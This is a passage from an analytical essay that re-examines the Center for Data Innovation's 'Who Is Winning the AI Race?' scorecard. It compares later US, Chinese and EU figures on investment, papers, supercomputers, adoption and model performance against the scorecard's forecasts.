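Another objection is that China may not be running the same race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost only people in the West promote the stronger versions of the race story. On this view, the real race is between mainly American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Castro and McLaughlin, by contrast, wrote in 2019 that China had clearly stated its ambition to dominate AI. Both could be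 right, since a government can want its AI industry to lead the world without racing to build general intelligence.

The safety objection does not depend on whether the race is real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, or even the belief in one, makes developers less likely to take technical precautions and research groups less likely to cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) similarly warned that continued talk of an AI arms race could worsen the competition. A scorecard of who is winning adds to such talk, though probably not much if few policymakers used it.

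Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot had answered part of this criticism in the 2019 report, where they ask whether the race is zero-sum, with one side gaining only what another loses. Castro and McLaughlin say it partly is. Countries whose firms fail to develop successful AI products risk losing world market share, and slow adopters risk losing it in industries such as finance, manufacturing and mining. Countries that underinvest in AI research, particularly for military uses, put their security at risk. But Castro and McLaughlin accept that open science benefits everyone. One of their examples is a system for diagnosing childhood illnesses, which Chinese and American researchers trained on the records of 600,000 Chinese patients.

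This is a reasonable answer to anyone who denies that countries compete over AI at all, but it does not fit the Center's scoring method. The formula treats every indicator as zero-sum, so an extra Chinese paper takes points from the United States and the EU even if researchers there learn from it. The scorecard has no indicator for military AI, where the case for rivalry is strongest. A country can also keep its banks and factories competitive with AI developed abroad, so a low score for development doesn't necessarily mean that those industries will lose market share.

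## What has become of its forecasts since 2021?

Castro and McLaughlin forecast that, without significant changes in American or European policy, China would eventually catch up with the United States and the EU would stay behind both. The forecast about China had no date, so it cannot yet be proved wrong, but nearly six years of evidence show whether the gap has narrowed.

### What changed in policy

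The United States did change its policies, though not always as Castro and McLaughlin had advised. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, provided about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and in 2023 it tightened the rules. Castro and McLaughlin had not asked for these restrictions, and had cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast that overly broad ones could reduce the US share of the world chip market by eight percentage points. In December 2025 Donald Trump partly relaxed the controls by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved customers in China.

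*Who Is Winning the AI Race?* called for the United States to grant more H-1B visas, but in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

The EU at first did the opposite of what "Who Is Winning the AI Race?" recommended. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and making it easier to train AI on personal data.

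For most of the period, the EU kept to the course that the Center for Data Innovation had warned against, so its forecast about Europe can be fairly tested. The forecast about China is harder to judge, because if China has not caught up, the Center could reply that the United States acted in time.

### The scorecard's measures, then and now

| Measure | Year | United States | China | EU or Europe |
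|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | 2019 | $14.3bn | $5.6bn | $3.2bn |
| | 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |
| Share of the world's AI papers | 2018 | 18% | 28% | 23% |
| | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Machines in the TOP500 | 2020 | 113 | 214 | 91 |
| | June 2026 | 162 | 30 | about 154 |
| Firms adopting AI | 2018 | 22% | 32% | 18% |
| | 2025 | 90% | 88% | 91% |

The old and new figures come from different databases and surveys, and the newer ones mostly cover Europe rather than the EU. The 2025 adoption figures cover North America and Greater China rather than the United States and China. Comparing the regions within a given year is therefore safer than calculating growth rates from the table.

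Investment has moved furthest from the forecast. Chinese AI firms raised about 39 per cent as much as American ones in 2019 and about 4 per cent as much in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was larger than that year's private AI investment in China and Europe combined.

Stanford HAI warns that these figures understate Chinese spending because they leave out government guidance funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. But even if the funds had invested all of that within ten years and continued at the same rate in 2025, China's total would be only about $31 billion, or 11 per cent of the American figure. Some of the money may also have been wasted. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, cites Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity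 was idle.

China has increased its lead in the number of AI research papers published, from about one and a half times as many as the United States in 2018 to 2.4 times as many in 2024. All three shares in the table fell partly because the newer database lists no country for 39 per cent of papers. If that gap affects a larger share of one country's papers than the other's, the 2024 ratio is inaccurate too.

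Chinese papers also received the largest share of citations in 2024, at 20.6 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for Europe and 12.6 per cent for the United States. These shares are based on total citations, whereas the 2021 report used an average per paper. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of papers gives a rough substitute for that average: about 1.7 for the United States, 1.8 for Europe and 1.2 for China. By this measure, the average Chinese paper has less influence than the others, as it did in 2018, while Europe is now about equal to the United States. China does better among the most influential papers, contributing to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American number fell from 64 to 46.

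### What happened to China's supercomputers?

China's fall from 214 machines to 30 mostly reflects a change in reporting. According to Haag, China stopped submitting its machines to the TOP500 around 2023. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class machines, which can do about a billion billion calculations a second, but no longer took part. As the minimum speed for entry rises, older Chinese machines drop off the list and few new ones replace them.

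China has started submitting machines to the TOP500 again, but selectively. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen built with Chinese processors, entered the list in first place. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 30 Chinese machines on that list. LineShine was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) said that China had reported no other big system. At least one smaller Chinese machine was also new, a China Telecom system described by the Russian site ServerNews in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

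This means the count is no longer a good indicator. It now depends on which machines Chinese institutions choose to disclose, and LineShine adds no more to it than the machine in 500th place, which is about 770 times slower. The scorecard's other TOP500 indicator, total computing power, does reflect LineShine's size, since LineShine supplies about 11 per cent of the list's total performance, but it also leaves out the undisclosed machines.

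First place is also weak evidence of strength in AI. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the machine came fourth on a test of mixed-precision arithmetic, which is faster but less exact and suits AI training, because LineShine has no dedicated accelerators for it. In Reuters's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), experts said the result might show more about Beijing's wish to look self-sufficient than about its standing in AI.

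Haag gives a better measure, the capacity of known AI supercomputers. In mid-2025 the United States controlled 74 per cent of that capacity, China 14 per cent and the EU 4.8 per cent. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Haag considers the data for China unreliable because smuggled and domestic chips are both hard to count.

### Has China kept its lead in adoption?

Whether China still leads in adoption depends on the survey. The 2025 figures in the table come from the consultancy McKinsey, which asked whether organisations used AI in at least one business function. On that question, China was 13 percentage points behind North America in 2023 and two behind in 2025. Every region is now near 90 per cent, so the question is of little use for ranking them.

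Haag cites two other surveys that put China well ahead. In one, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, the figure was 89 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the United States. In the other, by Japan's communications ministry, generative AI use was 81 per cent in China and 69 per cent in the United States.

Official statistics, which include far more small firms, show much lower rates of 9.4 per cent in the United States, 9.9 per cent in France and 19.8 per cent in Germany. Haag lists no official figure for China. The American survey covers the past two weeks and the European one covers the year, so Germany's lead may be partly due to this difference.

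### What would the scorecard show now?

Putting the new figures for these four measures through the 2021 formula, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives a rough answer. (For adoption, this means multiplying the McKinsey rates by the old workforce figures, as the authors did with theirs, and changing only the indicator for firms adopting AI.)

| Indicator | Weight | US lead over China, 2021 update | US lead over China, new figures |
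|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 5 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| AI papers | 4.5 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Number of supercomputers | 2 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Firms adopting AI | 5 | −3.3 | −2.5 |

The overall American lead over China grows from 12.7 points to about 16.4. Keeping the 2020 supercomputer count gives about 15.1, which is a fairer figure because the change in that count is mostly an artefact. These four indicators carry only 16.5 of the 100 points, so a full update could give a different result. Still, by the scorecard's own method, there is no sign here that China is closing the gap.

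### How far behind are the Chinese models?

However, American and Chinese models, which the scorecard did not measure, are now close in performance. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that they have traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

That percentage is less informative than it looks. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings behind it, which come from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of the rating means little. The difference of 39 points can be turned into an expected rate of wins:

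1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a small but real lead. Arena scores reflect which answers people like, so the higher-scoring model need not be better at hard technical work.

Another way to measure the gap is in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

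Both compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, people often treat the lag as a measure of how far China is behind the United States. This is only an approximation, since a Chinese developer may have a closed model better than its open ones, and American laboratories may have better models that they have not released.

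The United States also still produces more of the important models than China. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations. Stanford HAI counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models on that list for 2025, including 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba.

China's models have come within months of those of the United States in capability, while the country has fallen far behind in private investment. If the forecast was about capability, it has largely come true, although even a three-month lag means that the gap has not quite closed. The result is also evidence against the scorecard's heavy use of start-up funding, because venture figures leave out what large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own models, and a developer a few months behind can learn from published research and the leaders' products.

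### Did the EU stay behind both?

Europe has overtaken China in private AI investment. China had been ahead every year from 2016 to 2019, and Castro and McLaughlin thought the EU's relative standing would probably drop once it lost Britain's share. In 2025 Europe raised $20.9 billion to China's $12.4 billion, and it was still ahead without Britain's $5.9 billion. Europe also had 639 newly funded AI companies, compared with 161 in China. Much of Europe's lead is due to Chinese weakness, however. As a share of the American level, Europe's investment fell from 22 per cent in 2019 to 7 per cent in 2025.

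The forecast holds up much better on models. Stanford HAI counts one notable EU model for 2025, from France, compared with five from South Korea. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025) says in its report on France that Europe relies mainly on a single company, Mistral AI, for generative AI. Estimates cited by Stanford HAI put Mistral's annualised revenue at about $400 million, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic.

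The EU also stays third in the recalculated score, about 7.6 points behind China if the supercomputer count is left unchanged, compared with 8.7 in 2021. Castro and McLaughlin were right about Europe's place, but its low investment, scarce computing power and dependence on one developer are not evidence that regulation was the cause.

### How do later rankings order the three?

The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard project covering 25 countries and five technologies, ranks the United States first in AI, China second and Europe third. The Center ranked them in the same order, but for partly different reasons. The Harvard index scores algorithms and computing power, where it finds that the United States dominates, and lets readers change the weights. It also ranks China first in human capital, whereas the Center ranked China last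 of the three for talent.

Rosenbach and colleagues think China's data and people will help it close the gap if it can get around American export controls. They also consider Europe's regulatory environment an obstacle, as Castro and McLaughlin did.

China's rank varies widely across the four other indexes that Haag compares. It is second on Stanford's measure of AI activity, 11th on a general index of innovation, 23rd on governments' readiness for AI and 30th on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness. The last two measure how prepared countries are to use AI, and a country can build excellent models without scoring well on that. The United States is in the top three on all four.

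ITIF has continued to expect China to catch up. In *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center argued that China would eventually draw level with the United States or even overtake it, again without saying when.
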